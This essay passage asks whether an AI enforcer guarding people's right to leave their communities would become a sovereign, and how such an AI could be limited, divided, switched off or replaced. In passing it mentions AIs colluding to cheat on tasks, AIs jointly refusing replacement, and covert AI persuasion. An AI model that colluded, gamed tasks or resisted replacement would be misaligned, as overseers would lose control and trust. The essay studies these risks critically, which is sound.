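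Different models can also interpret the same rules differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three models judged whether AI responses complied with the rulebook that OpenAI publishes for its own models. Each pair of judges agreed on roughly 68 to 77 percent of the responses. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

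One of their disputes could easily arise in an archipelago. A parent wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and an AI had written one. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, but Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the rule about factual accuracy. UniGov would have to decide whether whole communities could teach such a curriculum.

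He and colleagues regard such disagreement as a defect that better rules can reduce. They tested a panel of models on 5,000 scenarios and found that the models agreed more often when given clearer rules or told which method of interpretation to use. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object that models disagree about what benefits humanity because "benefits humanity" has several reasonable meanings. If a system settles on one of them, its designers have made a choice about values that looks like the neutral application of a rule.

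Consistency is worth having when someone needs to know, before she packs, whether she may leave. It matters less on a question like the devotion treatment, where no answer is clearly right. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that some human judges choose to decide only the dispute in front of them, to leave the larger question open. An AI enforcer could do this too, but if it heard every case in the world, even its narrowest rulings would soon add up to a general policy.

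### The adviser everyone listens to

The enforcer could also change how people live just by talking to them. In UniGov's compulsory class, the list of communities always begins with the capital, which Alexander calls an "inoffensive, neutral option" for people with no preference. But the capital must have a rule about alcohol, a school curriculum and a day of rest, and any choice will offend somebody. If many people leave home without knowing where they want to go, the capital could become the largest community, and the enforcer would rule it directly.

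The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

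The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a later experiment, it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. People could also give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity, and talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

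The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

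So a ban on lying wouldn't stop an enforcer from influencing people. A nineteen-year-old might ask it about forty other communities and get several hundred true facts, while his parents have only supper time to argue for staying. The most thorough answer could also be the most persuasive, even if the AI only meant to help. It is uncertain how far this holds, because the AIs in the experiments were told to persuade.

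An enforcer that tried to steer people secretly would probably do much worse. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue with some users about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued against whatever view the user held, but only when the subject came up naturally.

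Eight weeks of this shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change. A broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them. That conversation shifted support by 21 points.

The hidden campaign had few chances to work. Four in ten of its targets never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about economics. People who probably had more of these conversations weren't more persuaded. The targets were also more likely than other users to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

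This is reassuring about chatbot companies, whose customers can go elsewhere, but much less so about an enforcer. Nobody can switch to another enforcer, and the AI has good reasons to raise the subject of leaving. If it spoke with each adult alone once a year, so that frightened members could ask for help, they would have a long, open conversation about where to live. That is much closer to the single conversation that moved people by 21 points than to the eight weeks of hints.

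These experiments tested opinions about public policy, and people are surely harder to talk into leaving their religion or their parents. The AI's effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But UniGov provides a ticket the next day, so someone persuaded to leave may have a new home before the effect wears off. A six-month waiting period would protect people from decisions they might regret, but it would also keep an abused wife in her husband's house for that time.

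### What Reddit did when its forums closed

Reddit resembles an archipelago in some ways. It has many thousands of forums, which volunteer moderators run under their own rules, and users can leave any of them with a click. The company that owns the site enforces a few rules for everybody.

In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge outside apps for access to its data. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, worked out that he would owe about $20 million a year. In June more than 8,000 forums closed to the public in protest. Most had planned to close for two days, but some stayed shut.

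Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told his staff that the protest would pass. The company then warned moderators that it could replace them if they didn't reopen their forums. Its code of conduct already required moderators to be active and engaged. Reddit applied what sounds like a rule against neglect to people who had closed their forums on purpose.

Some forums reopened but kept protesting. Members of one large picture forum voted to allow only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. Other forums labelled themselves as adult, which kept advertisements off their pages. Reddit removed the moderators of several of these forums.

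The company had a reasonable case. A small number of volunteers had shut millions of people out of discussions they had helped write, and many of the forums hadn't asked their members first. Huffman compared the moderators to landed gentry and suggested letting users vote them out. But the closures also cost Reddit advertising, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its ruling had a good justification and also made it money, a kind of case that Nozick mentioned in brackets but didn't resolve.

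Users were free to leave, and some moved to other sites, but most stayed because they couldn't take the old discussions or the other members with them. Apollo shut down at the end of June. In 2024 Reddit changed its system so that moderators need the company's permission to make a public forum private.

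## Would the AI be the sovereign?

Reddit's moderators ran their forums much as they liked until they did something the company wouldn't accept. The company had always had the final say, but for years hardly anyone had reason to notice. An AI enforcer could likewise leave communities alone for decades and still be the sovereign, with the final say over them and nobody above it. Whether it would count as one depends partly on the definition of a sovereign, which political and legal philosophers have disputed for centuries.

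### Who can overrule it?

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a ruler must hold several powers at once to keep the peace, including commanding the army, judging disputes, raising money and controlling what people teach. He thought a ruler who gave one away would soon lose the use of the others, because courts can't enforce their judgments without an army and an army won't last without money. UniGov has some of each power, including some control over teaching through its compulsory class.

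A night-watchman AI would leave teaching to the communities. Hobbes would expect this to cause trouble, since he thought preachers could frighten people into rebellion. But rebellion threatens rulers because they depend on soldiers and taxpayers. An AI with its own robots and power stations could ignore what preachers taught, so it could be sovereign with fewer powers than kings have needed.

Hobbes also held that anyone who may limit a king's power is supreme, and the king is not. By this test, the AI works for the communities if they can change its rules and make it comply. If nobody can enforce the limits in its constitution, the AI has only made a promise to itself, and Hobbes thought that anyone who can bind himself can also release himself. The right to leave would then last only as long as the AI chose to honour it.

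The English legal philosopher John Austin looked at behaviour instead. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), he defined a sovereign as a definite human superior whom most of a society habitually obeys and who doesn't habitually obey anyone else. Austin would not call an AI enforcer sovereign if it took orders from a human council and had never refused one. But if the council asked the AI what to order before every vote and always took its advice, each would habitually follow the other, and nobody could tell which was in charge until they disagreed.

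Taken literally, Austin's word "human" means that no AI could ever be sovereign. He would have to look for the sovereign among the people behind it, such as the company that trained it. If they were long dead and the AI obeyed nobody, he would have to conclude that the communities had no sovereign. That would be a fault in his definition, because the communities would still all obey the same power every day.

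### A scorer nobody can send off

H. L. A. Hart thought Austin had confused authority with getting people to obey. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he imagined a king, Rex, whom people have obeyed for years. Rex dies and his son gives his first order. Nobody has a habit of obeying the son yet, but the order is law because people accept a rule about who succeeds. A gunman can also make people obey, but no accepted rule gives him the right to give orders.

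On Hart's account, the AI could be supreme without being sovereign. The rules could make its rulings final, like a top court's, without letting it tax anyone or amend the constitution. Hart compared such a court to the official scorer in a game. Nobody can appeal the scorer's decisions, but a rule still defines what counts as a goal, and the scorer can apply it wrongly. If he starts awarding points as he pleases, the players must either stop accepting his rulings or play a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion."

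Hart's distinction between a supreme official and a sovereign is sound, but it means little in practice unless people can notice that the official has changed the rules and can stop taking part. It works for games because players can walk off the pitch. People in an archipelago would have nowhere to go, and if AIs held every office that mattered, no official would refuse to carry out a bad ruling. Hart called a society "deplorably sheeplike" if only its officials accepted the rules and everyone else merely obeyed, though he thought it could still have a legal system.

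### The virus

Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi Party, opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the line "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He used "exception" to mean an emergency in which the ordinary rules no longer apply. He argued that no one writing a constitution can foresee every emergency or what each will require, so somebody has to decide whether one has begun and what to do about it.

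Suppose a laboratory in one community accidentally releases a virus that kills one person in five and spreads before anyone feels ill. The AI closes every border for sixty days. Most people would probably thank it, but the AI that guarantees their right to leave would be preventing them from leaving. If the founders had limited all closures to sixty days, the virus might still be spreading when the limit was reached.

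A human assembly could have the power to end the emergency. In the 1920s, Germany's constitution let the president rule by emergency decree but let parliament cancel the decrees. When parliament cancelled some in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it and reissued them. An AI might never defy the assembly so openly, but the assembly would depend on the AI for nearly everything it knew about the virus. On Schmitt's account, the people would be sovereign only if they could overrule the AI even while it was warning them that many of them would die as a result.

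An AI that did the enforcer's job well would probably pass Schmitt's test, because it would be the first to see an emergency coming and often the only one able to stop it. But the test is a poor guide to ordinary life. An enforcer that closes the borders once a century and one that closes them every month would both pass, though the first is much easier to live under.

### The company that becomes a state

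In Part I of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes how a state could arise without anyone claiming a right to rule. People without a government hire companies to protect them. When two companies' clients quarrel, the companies fight or agree on a common judge. Eventually one company, or a group of companies under one system of courts, protects nearly everyone in the area. A few people don't join and enforce their own rights.

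Nozick thinks everyone has a right to resist being punished after an unreliable or unfair trial, and may have a company do so for them. The dominant company therefore stops outsiders from trying its clients by methods it considers unreliable. The outsiders have the same right against the company but are too weak to use it, so the company alone decides which trials count, even though it has no special right to. Nozick calls this a de facto monopoly. He adds that the company must compensate the outsiders for stopping them from enforcing their own rights. The cheapest way to do that is to protect them too, which makes the company a minimal state.

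An AI would fit this story better than any company could. If its court convicted an innocent person in one case in 100,000, and a human jury did so in one case in fifty, the AI could honestly judge every human court unreliable. It might then stop a village that had always tried its own thieves from trying anyone under the AI's protection, which would soon mean everyone. People could agree beforehand to accept the village court's verdicts, as monks accept an abbot's, but those born in the village would have made no such agreement.

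However, each person in Nozick's story hires their own protector and could switch to another. If a few companies and governments installed an AI, people wouldn't have chosen it this way, so Nozick's argument wouldn't make it legitimate. If part of the AI's job was to stop anyone from building a rival, nobody could ever switch, and it would in fact be the state, whatever its founding document called it.

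### The kindly master

Even a legitimate ruler can leave people unfree, according to a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. Its leading modern defender, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, writes in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that the Romans regarded slaves as completely unfree no matter how much latitude their masters gave them. A slave with a kind master might choose his own work and friends for forty years, but always with his master's permission.

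Pettit says that someone dominates you in a choice if they can interfere in it more or less at will, whether or not they ever do. Interfering includes removing an option, penalizing it, or misrepresenting it. His modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. The employer lets the worker say anything at election time, but the worker still depends on the employer's goodwill.

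Pettit thinks that to be free, people need enough security in their basic liberties, such as speaking, associating and moving home, to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This standard, which he calls the eyeball test, doesn't require perfect protection. Law provides much of the security, but he thinks fear of being slighted or ostracized can sometimes be enough to restrain the rich. That fear would hardly restrain an AI, which doesn't live among neighbours who could shun it.

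*Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), by the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that a superintelligence that cared about people would still treat them as a kind owner treats pets. If the only thing stopping it from harming us is that it doesn't want to, we are still subject to its will. Sparrow argues that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

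The right to leave reduces a community's power to dominate its members. An abbot, for example, has much less power over his monks if any of them can be gone by tomorrow. But the right does nothing about domination by the enforcer, which nobody can leave. A master might own forty farms, treat his slaves kindly on all of them, let them move between farms whenever they like, and let them vote on the rules on some. They would be better off than almost any slaves in history, but he would still own them, and they could move only because he allowed it.

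On Pettit's account, a master who took nothing would still be a master. The comparison is unfair to the AI in one way, since slave owners lived off their slaves' work and the AI might take nothing from anybody, but that difference doesn't excuse the AI.

### Traffic lights

Scott Alexander would deny that enforcement by an AI need be sinister. He regards the state as a service provider, and its services may be automated like any others. Traffic lights replaced police officers at most busy junctions long ago, and few drivers feel less self-governing for obeying them. If a machine can keep the peace better than officials can, insisting on officials seems perverse.

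The argument works for traffic lights because the city can move them. A driver who thinks a junction is dangerous can complain to the council, and voters can replace the council. The argument therefore depends on who controls the service, and in the night-watchman version of Alexander's designs there might be nobody left who could control the AI. If so, people couldn't cancel the service, complain to a regulator or switch to another provider, and they would be customers only in a weak sense.

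Amodei made a similar distinction when he denied supporting a handover. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei accused the news site Axios of confusing an AI that governs society with one that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which might be more efficient but wouldn't be worth the loss of self-determination. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea." Both men's companies sell automation, so they have a commercial reason to separate it from government.

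The separation between performing tasks and governing is real, but an enforcer would cross it constantly. Within a minute, the AI might perform two tasks, hearing a woman call for help and sending a vehicle, and also govern by deciding whether her father's threat counts as coercion.

### A machine that can't break its rules

Another reply is that the AI's power, though enormous, isn't arbitrary. If the AI can act only as its rules allow, nobody depends on its whims. The American political theorist Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), counts power as arbitrary only when no effective and commonly known rules, procedures or goals constrain it. An AI that followed its published rules without fail wouldn't dominate anyone by that standard, but it seems that a state that enforced a cruel caste system exactly as written wouldn't either.

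Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean unchecked. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes a stricter definition from the philosophers Samuel Arnold and John Harris, under which power is arbitrary unless its rules give the people subject to it some control over how it is used. A constitution that nobody alive can amend gives them no such control, however reliably the AI follows it.

The reply still has some force. A mountain limits where people can go without dominating them, because it has no will. If the AI were just as mechanical, it would be hard to say whose will people were subject to. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) suggests an answer with the example of an AI assistant that won't let its owner buy meat. If that is coercion, the people primarily responsible are those who decided how to align the assistant. Similarly, a perfectly obedient enforcer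 would carry out the will of whoever wrote its rules. They might be a few hundred people in the 2030s, and they would still be ruling people born in 2400.

Sparrow doubts that such a machine is possible. To preserve freedom, the AI would have to be unable to act against people's interests, and he doesn't think anyone could impose that on a superintelligence. He also suspects that a machine with such limits on its desires might not count as an agent, and so wouldn't be intelligent. Luck answers this last point well by noting that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks that makes us less intelligent.

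### Is all domination bad?

Luck's main reply is that a good enough master might be worth having. If we should never want anything to have unchecked power over us, we should hope that God doesn't exist, because even a perfectly good God could interfere in our lives and we couldn't stop it. Many people who value freedom would like there to be a God, so perhaps they don't want to be completely free.

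Luck then imagines two futures. In both, a friendly AI gives people technologies that eventually corrupt them, and they decide to attack every alien civilization that might threaten their luxury. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops them. The second future seems better, even though the AI dominates people in it. Luck concludes that we should want optimal freedom, which is as much as we can have while something wiser can still step in for the right reasons, as parents can with their children.

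The alien case shows that freedom isn't all that matters, and Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. But parents' power over their children ends when the children grow up. Luck accepts that adults aren't like children and isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master. People would have to make that judgment before it took power, and they might never be able to reverse their decision.

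Luck also points to a passage in Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). After setting out how a state could avoid dominating its citizens, Pettit admits that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could keep such a state going. An incorruptible AI might be better than people at running institutions that prevent domination, but the citizens would still need some power over the AI, because otherwise they would be at its mercy.

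### The objection from self-determination

In November 2026, Ruxandra Teslo and Jack Despain Zhou published essays against handover that don't rely on the AI being cruel. Teslo describes people as the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization whose direction they no longer decide, and finds it difficult to see what democracy would mean there. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she also argues that a permanent transfer of power could prevent later generations from making their own choices.

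An archipelago would partly answer her, because democracy could survive inside the communities. A town could vote on its schools, taxes and day of rest. But people also have to decide some things together. They might want to end the farming of animals everywhere or keep the moon free of factories, and they couldn't do either by moving to another town.

Zhou was about to become a father when he wrote, and he didn't want his daughter "swept up in a future of someone else's design." He thinks everyone who seeks power puts their own interests first, however much they talk about other people's. He wants a future in which people can improve themselves, and he would consider it a defeat if all their problems were solved for them.

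He also says he hears the voice of one AI, Claude, in conference slides, videos and the articles that people send him to publish. If all the communities in an archipelago wrote their sermons and school plays with the same AI, they might start to sound alike without any law requiring it.

Zhou half hopes that if powerful men do hand the future to a machine, it will remember what people wrote and hand it back. That would be far better than most outcomes. But people would have regained self-rule only because the AI wanted them to have it, and Pettit would say they still had a master unless they could then keep self-rule by their own power.

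One answer to Teslo and Zhou is that nobody consented to the governments we have now. David Hume made this point in 1748 against philosophers who thought that people consent to a government by not leaving. He compared this to saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep has agreed to obey the captain because he doesn't jump into the sea. As far as consent goes, an AI enforcer would be no different from the government of France. But the French have replaced their constitution several times since Hume wrote, and people might not be able to replace an AI enforcer.

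Another answer is that most people already have almost no say in where humanity is going. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that a typical American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of casting the deciding vote in the 2008 presidential election. Someone who gave up that chance for a secure right to live in any of a thousand communities would probably have more control over her own life. But people who each had very little influence have achieved a great deal together, including ending legal slavery and winning votes for women. An offer could be good for each person who accepted it and still make all of them lose something they valued.

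Mowshowitz knows of no better plan than a handover, except not building superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control by using well-behaved AIs to monitor the others and hold them below a dangerous level. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but thinks the plan would require a cap on how fast AI improves, and says Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants superintelligence without a handover, but it doesn't make a handover legitimate. Someone who shares Zhou's view could conclude that nobody should build superintelligence.

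### Would people be permanently disempowered?

Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe" for more than extinction. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), includes anything that permanently and drastically destroys the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines the term as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and includes worlds in which civilization survives but can't escape a terrible form.

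Neither definition is about who is in charge. People could lose all political power forever without an existential catastrophe, if the world that followed was nearly as good as any they could have made. They could also keep power and cause an existential catastrophe themselves. Whether an archipelago under an AI would be a catastrophe depends on how good its future would be and whether anyone could still correct its mistakes.

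If people can change the enforcer's rules, they haven't lost control. The AI might do almost all the work of government, but Hobbes would call the people sovereign, and most futures would remain open to them. But a formal power to override a superintelligence means little if people can't use it in practice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that central banks can be independent partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. Replacing officials or rewriting their mandates can fix an institution that dominates people, but it can't close the gap in ability between people and a superintelligence.

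Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that in five to twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore." Voters in that position could approve a new rule every week without controlling anything, because they would rely on the AI to tell them what each rule would do. If they had sometimes changed a rule against the AI's advice and the AI had obeyed, that would be a good sign that they were still in charge.

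If people can choose among communities but can't change the enforcer, they are free in much of their daily lives but disempowered as a species. They might hardly mind, but any mistake in the framework would be permanent, and even a small clause could do enormous damage. Bostrom estimates that the earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives, assuming a billion people at a time for a billion years. At a hundred years each, that is 10¹⁸ years of life. His lower limit for the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years. If the founders forbade settlement beyond the earth, perhaps to stop anyone from escaping the enforcer, humanity would lose at least 99.99 percent of that future, and far more by Bostrom's estimates. People who don't think the number of lives matters would be less troubled by this.

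Ord would also object that installing an enforcer nobody can change is an irreversible step taken too early. He wants humanity to make itself safe and then spend a long time thinking about what it values before doing anything irreversible.

In practice, people might be unable to change the rules or choose where to live. The AI could still promise everyone the right to leave, but all the communities might have become alike, none might admit them, or their upbringing might have left them unable to live anywhere else. If this lasted and people's lives were miserable, it would be the kind of inescapable dystopia Ord describes. If their lives were pleasant, Bostrom might still count it as a catastrophe, provided it fell far enough short of what they could have had. The residents might disagree with him, since they would never have seen anything else.

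## Can the enforcer be limited, divided or replaced?

Letting people change the enforcer would allow them to fix a mistake in the framework that might otherwise last forever, but it would also allow somebody to change the enforcer for the worse. For example, if the leaders of several strict communities gained control of the enforcer's rules, they could make anyone who wanted to leave give ten years' notice, and the enforcer would apply the new rule as efficiently as the old one.

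Making the enforcer impossible to change would lock in its founders' mistakes, but allowing changes creates a risk that some group will capture it and use it for its own ends. That group could then lock in its own changes by ordering the enforcer to accept no more.

Capture might even happen before the enforcer exists. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticizes a plan that Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option. Under this plan, the AI companies that care most about safety would build the most powerful AI first, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to cruder plans for dominance, because in both a small group sure of its own goodness races ahead of everyone else. If such a group then wrote the enforcer's rules, no safeguard in those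 rules would protect people from the group.

### A short list of powers

The simplest limit is a written mandate that lists the enforcer's few jobs and forbids everything else. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and helps countries develop nuclear power. The essay credits the agency's success to its narrow mandate, and argues that if campaigners used the agency to promote feminism in Iran, it would lose its credibility and Iran would end up with a nuclear bomb.

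A short mandate protects the communities' self-rule and makes it easy to see when the enforcer goes beyond it. But governments may tolerate the International Atomic Energy Agency partly because it is weak. It has no army, and the essay admits that powerful countries can ignore it. Even North Korea, which is not very powerful, expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. An archipelago's enforcer would have to be strong enough to stop a community from doing the same.

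Written limits have worked less well on strong governments. The Tenth Amendment to the US Constitution reserves to the states or the people every power that the Constitution doesn't give the federal government, but the federal government grew enormously anyway. The essay says that anyone who wants a new central agency should be willing to close an old one. An archipelago could make that a rule and require the enforcer to give up a power whenever it gained one. The list of powers would stay short, but the enforcer could still interpret each one more and more broadly.

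In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. People hand over trust when AIs could turn on them and they rely on the AIs not to. An AI night watchman with all the weapons would make few decisions, but people would have to trust it almost completely.

That trust is hard to justify at present. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a November 2026 letter to the prime minister from the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saying there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. A narrow mandate doesn't limit an AI that ignores it. If nobody can amend the mandate, it is also a case of lock-in, though a short text has room for fewer mistakes.

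### Human judges

When an embassy refuses someone a ticket, she could appeal to a human court whose decisions the AI must obey. About 1,200 judges might be enough. If one person in a thousand has a case before the enforcer each year, and one in a hundred of those people appeals, a population of eight billion would produce 80,000 appeals a year. Four hundred panels of three judges could hear them all if each panel heard 200 cases a year.

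Human judges could catch a mistake that every copy of the AI makes. They could also decide questions that have no neutral answer, such as whether a religious order may offer its devotion treatment. The court would be difficult to capture if it chose its judges by lot from many communities, for one case at a time. Lock-in would also be less of a danger, since each new generation of judges could overrule the last.

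The court can't make anyone obey its rulings. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on the land of the Cherokee, a self-governing nation within the state's borders. Georgia had jailed a missionary for living there without a state licence, and it kept him in prison for most of a year after the ruling. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the Cherokee off their land. A court in an archipelago would be even weaker, because only the enforcer would be strong enough to carry out a ruling against itself.

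The judges would also get most of their facts from the AI, which might be very persuasive. If they sided with it in 999 cases out of 1,000, the AI might nearly always be right, or the judges might have stopped thinking for themselves. To find out, the court could have the AI recommend the wrong answer in a few cases and see whether the judges noticed.

Some supporters of handover would regard any such court as a step backwards. An essay from the research group Forethought argues that a system of government matters because of the quality of its decisions, and that democratic input matters much less when those decisions may affect billions of times more sentient beings than there are humans. If the AI judges better than people do, a successful appeal usually replaces a better decision with a worse one. That is a serious argument when everyone agrees on what a good decision is, but it is weaker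 in an archipelago, which exists because people disagree about that.

### Letting the communities amend the rules

Suppose an archipelago has 100 communities. Ten have 50 million people each and ninety have one million each, for a total of 590 million. Changing the enforcer's rules takes a two-thirds vote.

If each community has one vote, 67 small communities out of 100, with only 11 percent of the people, can change the rules for everyone. If votes are weighted by population, eight large communities can overrule the other 92. The founders might therefore require any change to be approved by both two-thirds of the communities and two-thirds of the people. The eight large communities would then need the support of at least 59 small ones.

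This makes it harder for one group to rewrite the rules, but it also makes changes easy to block. Any 34 small communities, together holding under 6 percent of the population, can stop an amendment. If each of them decides by majority vote, about 17 million people, or 3 percent of the population, are enough.

People in an archipelago can also create new votes by founding new communities. If one large community out of 100 split into fifty small ones, there would be 149 communities, and an amendment would need 100 votes. The fifty could block any amendment by voting together, because only 99 other communities would be left. The founders could give votes only to communities that had existed for thirty years, which would slow this down but favour old communities over new ones.

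Requiring unanimity wouldn't prevent capture either. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, any member of parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Neighbouring powers kept the country weak in the eighteenth century by bribing members to do so.

Who casts each community's vote matters even more. Alexander's charters allow absolute monarchies, and a monarch has a strong incentive to vote against the right of exit. The founders could require members to vote in person and in secret. But a majority of members might also want to make leaving harder, especially in a community that depends on its doctors or its richest taxpayers.

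If the enforcer's powers were easy to remove and hard to add, it would be easy to close the embassies, which would trap people inside their communities. A better rule would protect the right to leave itself, for example by letting people amend everything except that right. This would be deliberate lock-in, limited to the one feature that Nozick wanted to make permanent. People would still have to argue about what the freedom to leave includes, such as whether a community must teach its children to read.

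### A mandate that runs out

Under the amendment rules, the enforcer keeps its powers until enough people vote to change them. If its mandate has an end date, it instead loses those powers unless enough people vote to renew them.

England's Parliament controlled the army after 1689 by giving it legal powers that expired. The law that let officers punish mutiny lasted only about a year at a time, so a king who wanted a disciplined army had to keep calling Parliament to renew it. This worked partly because soldiers needed pay and could refuse unlawful orders, whereas an AI with its own robots might keep operating after its authority expired.

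The end date would therefore need to be physically enforced. The enforcer's computers could stop unless they received a new code every five years, and different communities could each hold part of the code. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026), Michael Dickens, a blogger who wants a pause in advanced AI development, proposes something similar for countries that agree to limit AI. He says they would need a way to shut down AI in any country that broke the agreement, such as a remote switch on every data centre.

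Even if the off switch worked, people might never dare to use it. If the enforcer stopped, nothing would prevent an invasion the next day, so the communities might renew it however badly it behaved. Egypt's parliament kept renewing a state of emergency from 1981 until 2012. Some communities could also use the renewal vote for blackmail. If renewal required two-thirds of the communities, the 34 small ones could threaten to end the peace unless the enforcer stopped sending embassies to them.

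Germany solved a similar problem by letting its parliament dismiss a chancellor only by electing another. The communities could likewise keep the old enforcer until they had agreed on a new one. This would prevent a gap in enforcement and leave much less scope for blackmail. But if they never agreed, the old enforcer would stay, and its mandate wouldn't really run out.

AIs might also give power back without anyone forcing them. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post on LessWrong, suggests several reasons. The AIs might finish a limited task and stop before the next one. They might be unable to go further without becoming more capable, and not know how to remain trustworthy if they did. They might also realize that they had the wrong goals and be honest enough to step down. The post concludes that people should keep their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

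If the AI's mandate might end, human staff would have to keep practising its work, because officials who hadn't settled a border dispute for fifty years would do it badly. Staff could handle enforcement in a few regions, with the AI ready to help.

### Several AIs instead of one

The founders could divide the enforcer's power among three AIs from different makers and require two of them to approve any use of force. Suppose each wrongly approves one case in a hundred. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least two will wrongly approve the same case about 3 times in 10,000. But if all three make a fifth of their mistakes on the same cases, the figure rises to about 22 in 10,000.

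The AIs seem likely to make the same mistakes, because models learn from much the same writing, and most that researchers have tested lean the same way politically. The AIs might also collude, as groups of agents at OpenAI reportedly did in 2026 to cheat on tasks.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, is more hopeful. He wants the whole AI community "to use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs" (*Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, 2026). A rival company has less reason to hide an AI's faults than the company that made it.

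Three AIs would be much easier to replace than one. People could retire one of them every five years while the other two kept the peace, so the whole enforcer would change every fifteen years without a gap. Anyone trying to capture the enforcer would need to control at least two of the AIs. But if all three agreed to refuse replacement, people would be as stuck as with a single AI. This arrangement would also fail if any one of them became strong enough to defeat the other two.

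In an archipelago, the AIs would sometimes disagree about whether a person may leave. An adult could be allowed to go if at least one AI approves, but this rule doesn't work so well for a nine-year-old.

### An AI for everyone

Naam (2026) would prefer to have no central AI at all. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* contrasts a "Singleton" world, where safety depends on the perfect design of one very powerful AI, with a "Plural" world, where nearly everyone has access to strong AIs. Naam expects accidents and crimes in the plural world, as with every technology since the printing press. But he thinks over-concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, and that plural societies have done the most for people's freedom and well-being. He therefore thinks anyone who says AI is different needs extremely strong evidence, not just thought experiments.

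Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing family stories about the government's lies. In the November interview, he says that competition between several companies reduces the risk of monopoly, and that models anyone can download reduce it further. He also thinks wide access helps people defend their own websites against attack. He would change his mind if he believed an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction.

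The history supports Naam less than he thinks. The plural societies he admires had police and courts that stopped citizens from killing each other. No such authority existed between countries, which fought two world wars in the same century. His evidence therefore supports having many centres of power under a common law at least as much as having many with nothing above them. A commenter on the July post made a related objection, asking Naam to imagine a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons."

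Dickens shares Naam's fear of concentrated power but doubts that AI will spread by itself. Whoever built a superintelligence first would have to choose to give it away, and if attack were easier than defence, a few malicious owners could do catastrophic damage. Dickens sketches a gradual approach:

1. Give everyone a personal AI that is smart but not superintelligent.
2. Build a slightly better one, too weak to defeat all the existing AIs together.
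3. Give everyone the better one, then repeat.

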